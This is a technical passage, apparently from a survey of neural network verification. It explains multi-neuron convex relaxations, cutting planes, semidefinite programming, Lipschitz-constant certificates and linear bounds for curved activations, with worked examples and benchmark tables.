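Gagandeep Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a method called k-ReLU in 2019. It takes a group of k unstable neurons and bounds every combination of their inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, such as z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. There are 3^k − 1 such combinations, or 8 for a pair. These bounds enclose the reachable inputs in a polytope, which for the small network is exactly the diamond. The method cuts the polytope into up to 2^k pieces, one for each on/off pattern, so that the ReLUs are linear on each piece. It then adds the ReLU outputs as extra coordinates, and the smallest convex set containing all the resulting pieces gives new inequalities for a linear program.

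Relaxing three neurons together involves bounding 26 expressions and handling up to 8 pieces, and a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three. Verifiers therefore keep the groups small and use only some of them. PRIMA, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the approach to other activation functions and computes approximate convex hulls to save time.

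k-ReLU can still miss a relation. For inputs between 0 and 1, the larger of x1 and x2 equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), so its maximum is 1. The triangle gives 1.5. Since there is only one unstable neuron to group, k-ReLU reduces to the triangle and also gives 1.5.

### Relaxing one neuron with all its inputs

Ross Anderson and colleagues (2018) relaxed a ReLU together with the linear layer before it. Their inequalities relate the ReLU's output h to the individual inputs x1, x2 and so on, instead of to the weighted sum z of those inputs.

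Suppose that a neuron computes h = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b), with positive weights and each xi between Li and Ui. Let t be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For any subset I of the inputs,

h ≤ (sum over i in I of wi·(xi − (1 − t)·Li)) + t·(b + sum over i not in I of wi·Ui).

When the neuron is on, the right-hand side replaces some inputs with their largest values, so it is at least h. When the neuron is off, h is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is again at least h. The inequality stays valid when the relaxation lets t take any value from 0 to 1. The same argument covers a negative weight after the sign of its input is flipped.

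For the first neuron of the small network, choosing x2 as the only member of I gives h1 ≤ x2 + (1 − t) + t = 1 + x2. Similarly, the second neuron has h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, although neither inequality involves both neurons. The triangle's upper line, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2, so a high x1 can offset a low x2 in the bound.

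A neuron with n inputs has 2^n of these inequalities, too many to list, but a verifier can add them as needed. Given a candidate solution, it finds the most violated inequality in one pass over the inputs, keeping the smaller of each input's two possible terms.

Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verification algorithms on such inequalities in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). The faster one, which propagates bounds without a solver, outperformed the strongest possible neuron-by-neuron relaxation on a standard set of networks. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues addressed the large number of constraints in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021). They optimize the dual, where each inequality has a multiplier, and keep only a few multipliers nonzero at a time.

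### Cutting planes in bound propagation

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is an example of a cutting plane, a linear constraint that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds cutting planes to back-substitution by giving each one a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since 2 − h1 − h2 is never negative, adding β times this quantity to y can only increase the upper bound's starting expression:

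y ≤ h1 + h2 + β(2 − h1 − h2) = (1 − β)(h1 + h2) + 2β.

For β between 0 and 1, the usual upper lines give (1 − β)(x1 + 2) + 2β, whose maximum over the square is 3 − β. At β = 1, the bound is 2. A verifier can tune β together with the slopes α.

Finding useful cuts is the computationally demanding part. GCP-CROWN takes them from a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. BICCOS takes them from branch and bound. If the verifier has already proved the property for every input with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, it can exclude that combination from the remaining cases by requiring t1 ≤ t2. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, BICCOS without clipping proved only two or three more properties per benchmark than β-CROWN.

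### Joint bounds for only a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) saves time by computing joint bounds for only two or three neurons. The method scores each unstable neuron by estimating how case splits on it would affect the output range, then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. For each combination of these neurons with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, it finds a constant that makes the inequality valid. To tighten the constant, it computes one for every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest. It then solves linear programs with the new inequalities to update the bounds of all neurons, and repeats the process up to ten times.

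They added this to the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each. They compared it with two other versions, one that used DeepPoly alone for the initial bounds and one that used joint bounds on nearly all unstable neurons. All three versions used DeepPoly after the initial bounds. The table gives the number of queries solved, including those where Marabou disproved the property.

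| Activations in the network | Queries | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

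Most of the improvement over DeepPoly came from the 8 × 100 network. Bounding nearly all neurons jointly was usually too slow, but it solved every query on the network with products and softmax. The average time per solved query was 619 seconds with a few neurons bounded jointly, 751 with DeepPoly and 4,622 with nearly all neurons bounded jointly. These averages cover different sets of queries, and many easy queries took longer with joint bounds than with DeepPoly. The experiments do not compare the method with tuned slopes, which also improve on DeepPoly's initial bounds without a linear programming solver.

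### The universal convex barrier

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a joint relaxation, however large its groups of neurons, cannot give exact bounds for every network unless it covers the network's entire depth.

They first consider the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, with all neurons together. It solves the small network exactly, but it fails on the following one. The inputs again lie in [−1, 1], and the first hidden layer computes

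u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is 0, its term is 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input reaches. Later layers cannot rule out this point, because a layerwise relaxation only relates neighbouring layers and the rest of the network can be evaluated at any value of u, reachable or not. The output at (1, 1) is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a constant T makes the error at least T.

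Relaxing several consecutive layers together avoids this failure, but Mao and colleagues can restore it by adding layers that copy their input. The example above has five layers, counting matrix and ReLU layers separately, and inserting 46 copying layers after u brings the total to 51. A relaxation that covers 90% of the depth at a time handles 45 consecutive layers, so none of its constraints can connect the layers before the copies to the layers after them. As a result, the relaxation again allows the midpoint.

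The general theorem is that, for every fraction below 1 and every error T, there is a ReLU network on which a relaxation covering that fraction of the layers has an error of at least T. This holds for any input polytope with more than one point. Mao and colleagues call the result the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh. They checked their proofs with Lean, a proof checker.

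For each joint relaxation, the theorem gives a network on which that relaxation fails, although one that covers all the layers of that network would still be exact. This does not imply that joint relaxations fail on any particular trained network. How often trained networks resemble these networks is an empirical question.

### Rewriting the network or splitting the inputs

One way around the universal barrier is to change the network without changing the function it computes. The outputs y of the example above range from 1 to 2, so appending the calculation 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2) leaves every real output unchanged. The result also stays between 1 and 2 for any impossible value of y that the relaxation admits. The joint hull of the two new ReLUs keeps these bounds, so the layerwise relaxation gives the exact range. Separate triangles lose them, and if the earlier layers put y in [0,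 3], for example, the triangles allow results from 0.67 to 2.33.

This construction is useless as a verifier because it needs the exact range in advance, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that a layerwise joint relaxation bounds exactly. Maximilian Baader and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the triangle relaxation lacks this property, since no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1] has exact triangle bounds.

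A much weaker joint relaxation is enough for that function. Relaxing the single ReLU in x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) together with both inputs gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1. Repeating this step gives exact bounds on the largest of any number of inputs.

Branch and bound is the other way to overcome the barrier. Mao and colleagues prove that the layerwise relaxation becomes exact if the verifier splits the input region into convex pieces that remain convex polytopes at every later linear layer. In the example, the case u1 = 0 needs no further splitting, because the possible values of u form a straight segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). If the first neuron is on, splitting the second one leaves a triangle and another segment. Three pieces therefore suffice, even though some neurons in them are still unstable. A procedure that stops only when every neuron is stable needs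 at least six, because the network has six linear pieces.

Under these stopping rules, branch and bound never needs more pieces with the layerwise relaxation than with a neuron-by-neuron one, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. Fewer pieces may not mean less time, because computing a whole layer's convex hull for each piece can take far longer than a backward pass. Mao and colleagues suggest using efficient joint relaxations inside branch and bound. They write that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations, but Claudio Ferrari and colleagues had already published one guided by multi-neuron relaxations in 2022.

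## What do semidefinite programs and Lipschitz constants add?

The triangle relaxation encloses a ReLU neuron h = max(0, z) with straight lines. The neuron also satisfies three conditions that describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The third condition forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the other two force it to be the larger one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built a verifier on these conditions. It relates neurons in the same layer to one another, so the convex relaxation barrier does not limit it. Lipschitz constants instead bound how fast a network's output can change as its input moves.

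### From products to a semidefinite program

Maximizing an output under quadratic equations is as hard as the original problem, so the equations must be relaxed too. For the small network, P is the 5-by-5 table of pairwise products of 1, x1, x2, h1 and h2. Each condition is linear in the entries of P. For example, the third condition for the first neuron becomes h1² = h1·x1 + h1·x2. Similarly, an input between l and u satisfies x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu, which is x1² ≤ 1 for the first input.

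The only nonlinear requirement left is that P is a table of pairwise products of five numbers. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that w·Pw is at least 0 for every vector w. Every table of products satisfies this, because w·Pw is then the square of a single number. Optimizing a linear function under linear constraints and this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that solvers can handle.

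To bound y in the small network, let s = h1 + h2, which is y itself, and d = h1 − h2. Adding the third condition for both neurons gives h1² + h2² = x1·s + x2·d. Since s² + d² is twice the left-hand side, we can rearrange this to

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So s exceeds x1 by at most √2, and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves that y is at most 2.5. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons to show that the SDP can be tighter than the triangle linear program.

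The argument also works inside the relaxation because the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are always dot products of vectors. Each quantity becomes a vector, and its value is that vector's component along a fixed unit vector that represents 1. The equation above then holds for the lengths of the vectors. The optimum of the SDP is exactly 1 + √2, so some slack remains. At the optimum, the vector for x2 has length 1 but is perpendicular to the vector for 1, so x2 has the value 0 while its square has the value 1.

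For one neuron on its own, the SDP can be looser than the triangle. If z lies in [−1, 3], the triangle limits h to 0.75 at z = 0, while the SDP allows 0.87. A verifier can combine the two by adding the triangle's upper line to the SDP as a constraint.

The SDP's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a layer of m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1], random weights of +1 or −1, and an output that sums the neurons. The linear program's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear program's bound therefore grows at least as fast as m², and the SDP's at most as fast as m^1.5.

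### What the semidefinite program proves on digit classifiers

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three classifiers of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 per pixel. The first two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that an attack caused the classifier to get wrong, and the share that each method failed to certify.

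| Training | Attack | SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% |

This SDP certified at least 80% of the images for each network, although none of the networks were trained with it. The 100% in the last row makes linear programs look weaker than they are, because both methods used hidden bounds from interval arithmetic. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that a linear program verified 26.6% of images on the same network.

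The SDP also needs bounds l and u on the hidden neurons. Without the constraints these bounds place on the squares of the neurons, its certified error exceeded 90%. On the adversarially trained network, the SDP verified 82% of images with interval bounds. Dathathri and colleagues raised this to 91.0% by using tighter bounds from CROWN, while an attack left 93.4% correctly classified.

### A solver that never stores the matrix

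The standard way to solve an SDP is an interior-point method, which needs memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶ for a network with n neurons. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that the method would need 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons.

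Their own solver, SDP-FO, works on the dual problem. It proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply each constraint by a nonnegative number and add the results to the output being bounded. This gives a quadratic function c + g·x + ½x·Hx of all the activations x, which is at least as large as the output in every real run.
2. Rescale each of the N activations to [−1, 1] using its precomputed bounds. The vector (1, x) then has a squared length of at most N + 1.
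3. Combine g and H into one symmetric matrix. The quadratic function exceeds c by at most (N + 1)/2 times the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or by 0 if that eigenvalue is negative.
4. Adjust the multipliers by gradient steps to lower this bound, and repeat.

Extra multipliers, one for each activation, tighten the estimate in step 3. As with the other dual methods, the solver can stop at any time and the bound is still valid. It finds the eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors. Each product takes a few forward and backward passes through the network, so the solver never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

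Lanczos is approximate, and underestimating an eigenvalue would make the bound unsound, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final bound with an exact eigenvalue method. On a large convolutional network, the exact method takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for one Lanczos step.

They concentrated on networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. On a convolutional digit classifier with about 10,000 activations, verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 0.4% with linear programs to 87.8% with their solver. Attacks left 95.2% of images correctly classified, so verified accuracy could rise by at most another 7.4 percentage points. On a network of similar size for small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255, verified accuracy rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, against 53.0% under attack. The gap was wider on a network with about 20,000 activations, where the solver verified 32.8% of images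 and attacks left 64.0% correctly classified. Verifying a single image could take up to three hours on a graphics processor.

SDPs can also handle quadratic properties directly. Dathathri and colleagues tested their solver on the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. They tried to prove that the squared distance between the original and decoded images stays below a threshold for all codes near a given code. Their solver proved this for half of the test digits at a radius of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for IBP. The same kind of quadratic constraint can also bound probabilities when the input is random.

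### From a margin to a certified radius

A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs, the distance between its outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. If the margin at an input is m and the margin has Lipschitz constant L, the margin stays positive at every input closer than m/L, so the certified radius is m/L.

L is often a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores, with distances measured in Euclidean length. The margin m is the difference of two scores, so it can change by up to √2·L per unit of input distance. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the certified radius is m/(√2·L). With a margin of 3 and L = 2, this is about 1.06.

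The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1. In the small network, we measure input changes by the largest change in any coordinate. Each hidden neuron adds or subtracts the two inputs, so the first layer can double a change. The output layer adds the two neurons and can double it again, so the bound is 4.

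A tighter bound comes from the gradient, the vector of the output's slopes in each input. In the small network, it is

t1·(1, 1) + t2·(1, −1) = (t1 + t2, t1 − t2),

where t is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. For this way of measuring input changes, L is the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Interval arithmetic puts the first entry in [0, 2] and the second in [−1, 1], so L is at most 3. This is another dependency problem, because the first entry reaches 2 only if both neurons are on, and then the second is 0. The true sum is twice the larger of t1 and t2, so the true constant is 2.

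Since y is 0 at the centre of the square, y is at most L on the whole square. The three constants also give different certified radii for the property that y is at most 2.5.

| How L is bounded | L | Upper bound on y | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Interval bounds on the gradient | 3 | 3 | 0.83 |
| True constant | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Only the true constant proves the property on the square, which has radius 1.

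### LipSDP and its disputed variant

Fazlyab and colleagues compute tighter constants with an SDP called LipSDP. It compares two runs of the network on different inputs. Let Δz and Δh be the changes in a ReLU's input and output between the runs. The slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so

Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies this inequality for each neuron by a nonnegative weight and searches for the weights that prove the smallest L.

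For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The norm of each layer is √2 in Euclidean length, so their product is 2, although the true constant is 1. Write a and b for the changes in the two neurons. Adding 2a(Δx − a) ≥ 0 and 2b(−Δx − b) ≥ 0 to the squared output change (a + b)² gives

(a + b)² ≤ Δx² − (Δx − a + b)² ≤ Δx².

This proves L = 1 and captures the fact that the two neurons change in opposite directions.

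LipSDP has three variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight per neuron, as in the example, and LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer. LipSDP-Network adds weights that couple pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues presented LipSDP-Network as the most accurate, with bounds that nearly matched a simple lower bound on the true constant.

However, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that LipSDP-Network is unsound because it assumes that the slope inequality also holds for the difference between two neurons. Suppose that between the two runs one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by Δz = 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by Δh = 0 and 1. The difference in Δz is 0.5 and the difference in Δh is −1, so the expression that should be nonnegative is 2·(−1)·(0.5 + 1) = −3. (Pauli and colleagues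 report −2, which also refutes the inequality.) The original proof fails because it shifts the activation function by each neuron's own starting value, which gives the neurons different functions, and then applies a lemma for identical functions.

Pauli and colleagues built a network of two tanh neurons that approximates a cosine, whose slope reaches 1. LipSDP-Network accepts arbitrarily small values of L as bounds on this network's Lipschitz constant, so an estimate close to a lower bound is not evidence that this variant is accurate. The other two variants are sound because the counterexample does not affect constraints on individual neurons.

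Quadratic constraints can validly couple neurons. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies, including those that compare two runs of the layer. On a simple network, these constraints gave a smaller Lipschitz constant than the usual ones did. The full set is hard to use because the number of conditions describing it grows rapidly with the number of neurons, so practical methods would have to use only part of it.

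Running time is the main limitation of the sound variants. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. To handle 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants. This took about 12 minutes but ignores relations between pieces. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the many zeros in LipSDP's matrix to solve an equivalent problem. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than multiplying the layer norms.

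### Local constants

A local Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than a global one because it only has to hold within a given region, whereas a global constant must also cover inputs the network will never receive. In the small network, both neurons are on when x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the gradient is (2, 0) and interval arithmetic gives the exact constant, 2. On the mirror-image box, with x1 between −1 and −0.5, both neurons are off and the constant is 0. A certificate based on a local constant is valid only inside its region, so the certified radius cannot extend beyond the region's edge.

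Bound propagation bounds local Lipschitz constants in two stages. It first computes pre-activation bounds, then bounds the gradient by passing intervals backwards through the network, with a slope in [0, 1] for each unstable neuron. Weng and colleagues published a method of this kind, Fast-Lip, alongside Fast-Lin. In 2022, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues replaced the intervals in the backward pass with linear bounds. Sampling gradients in the region and taking the largest is faster but unsound, because the samples can miss the steepest point.

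SDPs can also compute local Lipschitz constants. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a mean certified radius 6.14 times the radius from the trivial bound, which is the product of the layers' norms.

### Networks built to have a known constant

Another option is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Computing this certificate takes one forward pass (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

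The constraint reduces accuracy because it limits how sharply a network can separate similar inputs. Designers therefore try to make each layer preserve Euclidean length in as many directions as possible, as an orthogonal matrix does. The small network's first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal one, so dividing both layers' weights by √2 gives a network that computes y/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

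ReLU is less suitable because it discards every negative value. MaxMin, an alternative, takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one, which preserves the length of the vector. Orthogonal convolutions are harder to construct than orthogonal matrices, and *Orthogonium* (2025) provides a library of them that supports features modern networks need, such as strides and groups.

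*LipNeXt* (2026) compares the certified accuracy of earlier designs, including AOL (Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, 2022) and SLL (Alexandre Araujo and colleagues, 2023), on small colour photographs. The radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Classes | Parameters | Unmodified images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 10 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
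| SLL X-Large | 10 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| SLL X-Large | 100 | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |

LipNeXt, which scales to more than a billion parameters, improves on these networks at every radius except 108/255 with ten classes, where AOL is still better. With extra training data, making LipNeXt larger continued to raise accuracy on unmodified images but lowered certified accuracy. Accuracy on unmodified images is still far below that of ordinary classifiers, which exceed 95% with ten classes.

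Randomized smoothing, the main alternative to Lipschitz-based methods for Euclidean certificates, takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these two families as the current state of the art for Euclidean perturbations. A smoothed classifier needs many forward passes for each input, and its certificate holds only with high probability.

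### Why boxes and balls favour different methods

A method can be tight on a box of inputs and loose on a ball (the inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original), or the other way round. The table gives upper bounds on y in the small network for the square and for the disc of radius 1. The true maximum of y is 2 on both.

| Method | Square | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's two lines | 3 | 2.41 |
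| SDP | 2.41 | 2 |
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 2 |
| Interval bounds on the gradient | 3 | 2.24 |

For the disc, the product uses each layer's Euclidean norm, √2, which accounts for cancellation within a layer because no short input can make both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 large. On the square, a layer's norm comes from its worst single neuron, and the next layer's norm is computed as if all its inputs could be at their worst together.

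Converting a certificate between a ball and a box loses precision. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so the corners of a box of radius ε are √3072·ε, or about 55ε, from its centre in Euclidean distance. A certificate for a ball of radius 108/255 therefore covers only a box of radius 1.95/255, and a certificate for a box of radius ε guarantees only a ball of the same radius.

Bound propagation has the opposite weakness. Its lines for each neuron depend only on l and u, so they must be valid on the whole box of pre-activation bounds. If the inputs to n neurons lie in a ball of radius ρ, the corners of the smallest box around that ball are √n·ρ from the centre. Concretization uses the ball itself, but the lines are already too loose by then.

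### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repairs this weakness by recomputing the constant in the linear bound while keeping the slopes from bound propagation. Suppose the bound is c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h, and z ranges over a ball of radius ρ centred on 0. The difference c·ReLU(z) − g·z changes by ci − gi for each unit that neuron i's input is above 0, and by gi for each unit below 0. Let qi be the smallest of these two rates and 0. The lowest value of the difference over the ball is −ρ times the Euclidean length of q, so this is the best possible h. Ordinary bound propagation instead uses −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of q's entries, which can be up to √n times larger in magnitude for n neurons.

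When the inputs range over the disc of radius 1, the pairs (z1, z2) in the small network fill a disc of radius √2. To bound y from above, we bound −y from below, with c = (−1, −1) and slopes g = (−1/2, −1/2), so q is also (−1/2, −1/2). Using the sum of the absolute values of q, which is 1, gives the same bound as back-substitution, y ≤ x1 + 1.41. Using the length of q, which is 0.71, gives y ≤ x1 + 1 and the exact maximum of 2.

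For balls centred elsewhere, Chiu and colleagues derive a formula for h from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation. The formula adds one parameter λ per layer, while a full SDP needs n² variables for a layer of n neurons. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune λ together with the slopes α. The √n improvement is a theoretical maximum, and the proof covers only a single layer of ReLUs on a ball centred at 0.

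They compared verifiers on 200 images per network. The table gives verified accuracy for four of the nine networks.

| Network | Radius | Under attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 38% | 29% |
| Digits, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Photographs, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% |
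| Photographs, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% |

The ConvLarge network for photographs has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, which is too large for a full SDP. On this network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, BICCOS took 282 seconds per image, and the product of layer norms took 1.2 seconds in total. On the small fully connected network, branch and bound with cutting planes beat SDP-CROWN. A full SDP verified 53% of images there, close to the upper bound from the attack, and took about 0.3 hours per image.

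Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have a small global Lipschitz bound, because otherwise few of the certificates would have been meaningful. This favours the product of layer norms and leaves LipSDP little room to improve on it. On CNN-A, another network for photographs, LipSDP took 1.7 hours to compute a constant that verified 39% of images. The product of layer norms verified the same share and took 0.2 seconds. SDP-CROWN verified 49%, so computing a bound for each image still helps considerably on networks trained to have a small global bound.

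## How are curved activations and products bounded?

Back-substitution needs only one line above and one line below each activation function between l and u, so it works for any function that a verifier can bound this way. Several joined segments would follow a curve more closely, but *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they would drastically reduce scalability, so verifiers usually use one line on each side.

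### The offset that makes a line sound

A line mz + b lies above f on [l, u] if b is at least f(z) − mz for every z in the interval. For a given slope m, the smallest sound offset b is therefore the maximum of f(z) − mz, and the minimum gives the best lower line with that slope. If f is smooth, these extremes occur at l, at u, or at a point where f has slope m and the line is tangent to it.

### Sigmoid and tanh

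The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, convex (curving upwards) below zero and concave (curving downwards) above it.

If u ≤ 0, the function is convex on the whole interval, so the best upper line is the chord, the straight line between the curve's two end points, and every tangent is a sound lower line. If l ≥ 0, the function is concave, so the chord is the best lower line and every tangent is a sound upper line.

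If l < 0 < u, the tangent at a point t above zero is a candidate upper line. It lies above the concave part of the curve. On the convex part, the curve's height minus the line's is largest at one of the two ends, so the tangent is sound if it is not below the curve at l. The tangent's height at l rises as t increases, so a binary search can find the smallest sound t, where the tangent passes through the curve's left end. Every larger t up to u is also sound, so a search that stops early can safely return a slightly larger value.

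When the curve's slope at u is greater than the chord's, no t up to u is large enough, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* proves that the chord is the tightest upper bound. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], the chord has slope 0.57 and the curve has slope 0.79 at 0.5, so the chord is the upper line. Lower lines follow the same rules with the graph rotated by half a turn.

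CROWN uses these tangents. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), DeepZ avoids the search but is less precise when the interval contains zero. DeepZ's two lines are parallel, and their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u.

### A worked case with tanh

Suppose the small network uses tanh instead of ReLU, so that y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2). The true maximum of y is 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.523, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both neurons still have inputs in [−2, 2].

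The binary search gives t = 0.77, where the tangent is 0.58z + 0.20. Adding the two neurons' lines cancels x2 and leaves y ≤ 1.16·x1 + 0.40, so y is at most 1.56. The table compares this bound with those from other upper lines.

| Method | Upper line for each neuron | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| DeepZ's parallel lines | 0.07z + 0.82 | 1.79 |
| Tangent at 0.77 | 0.58z + 0.20 | 1.56 |
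| Tangent at 1 | 0.42z + 0.34 | 1.52 |

### Why the smallest area can lose

The tangent at 1 gives the exact maximum, but a rule that minimizes the area between the line and the curve would not select it. A line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, so the rule selects the line that is lowest there. At the midpoint, z = 0, the tangent at 0.77 has height 0.20 and the tangent at 1 has height 0.34. The areas between these lines and the curve are 0.80 and 1.37, respectively.

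The area weights errors equally over the whole interval, but the bound on y depends on the error where the output is largest. Both neurons have input 1 there, and the tangent at 1 has no error at that input. Another output would need a different tangent, so the tangent point is a parameter that gradient ascent can tune for each property, like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line.

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) instead automatically tunes the settings of the tangent-point search. On a sigmoid network, its tangent points were distributed differently from CROWN's. On a tanh network for small colour photographs, the method verified one more instance at ε = 0.0039.

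### GELU and other functions that go down and up

GELU, a common activation in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It dips to −0.17 near z = −0.75 and returns towards 0 as z falls further, so its values at the ends of an input interval do not always bound it. On [−2, 0], the end values are −0.05 and 0, and an interval built from them would miss the dip.

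Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, give tunable bounding lines for GELU. If l < 0 < u, the upper line is the chord. For the lower line, they use binary search to find the tangent that passes through the curve's left end and the one that passes through its right end. Any tangent point between those two gives a sound bound, so the point can be tuned. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, GELU changes its direction of curvature at most once, and the rules for S-shaped functions apply. Sine needs a longer case analysis because an interval may contain several peaks, but this also gives a range of sound tangent points.

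### Max-pooling

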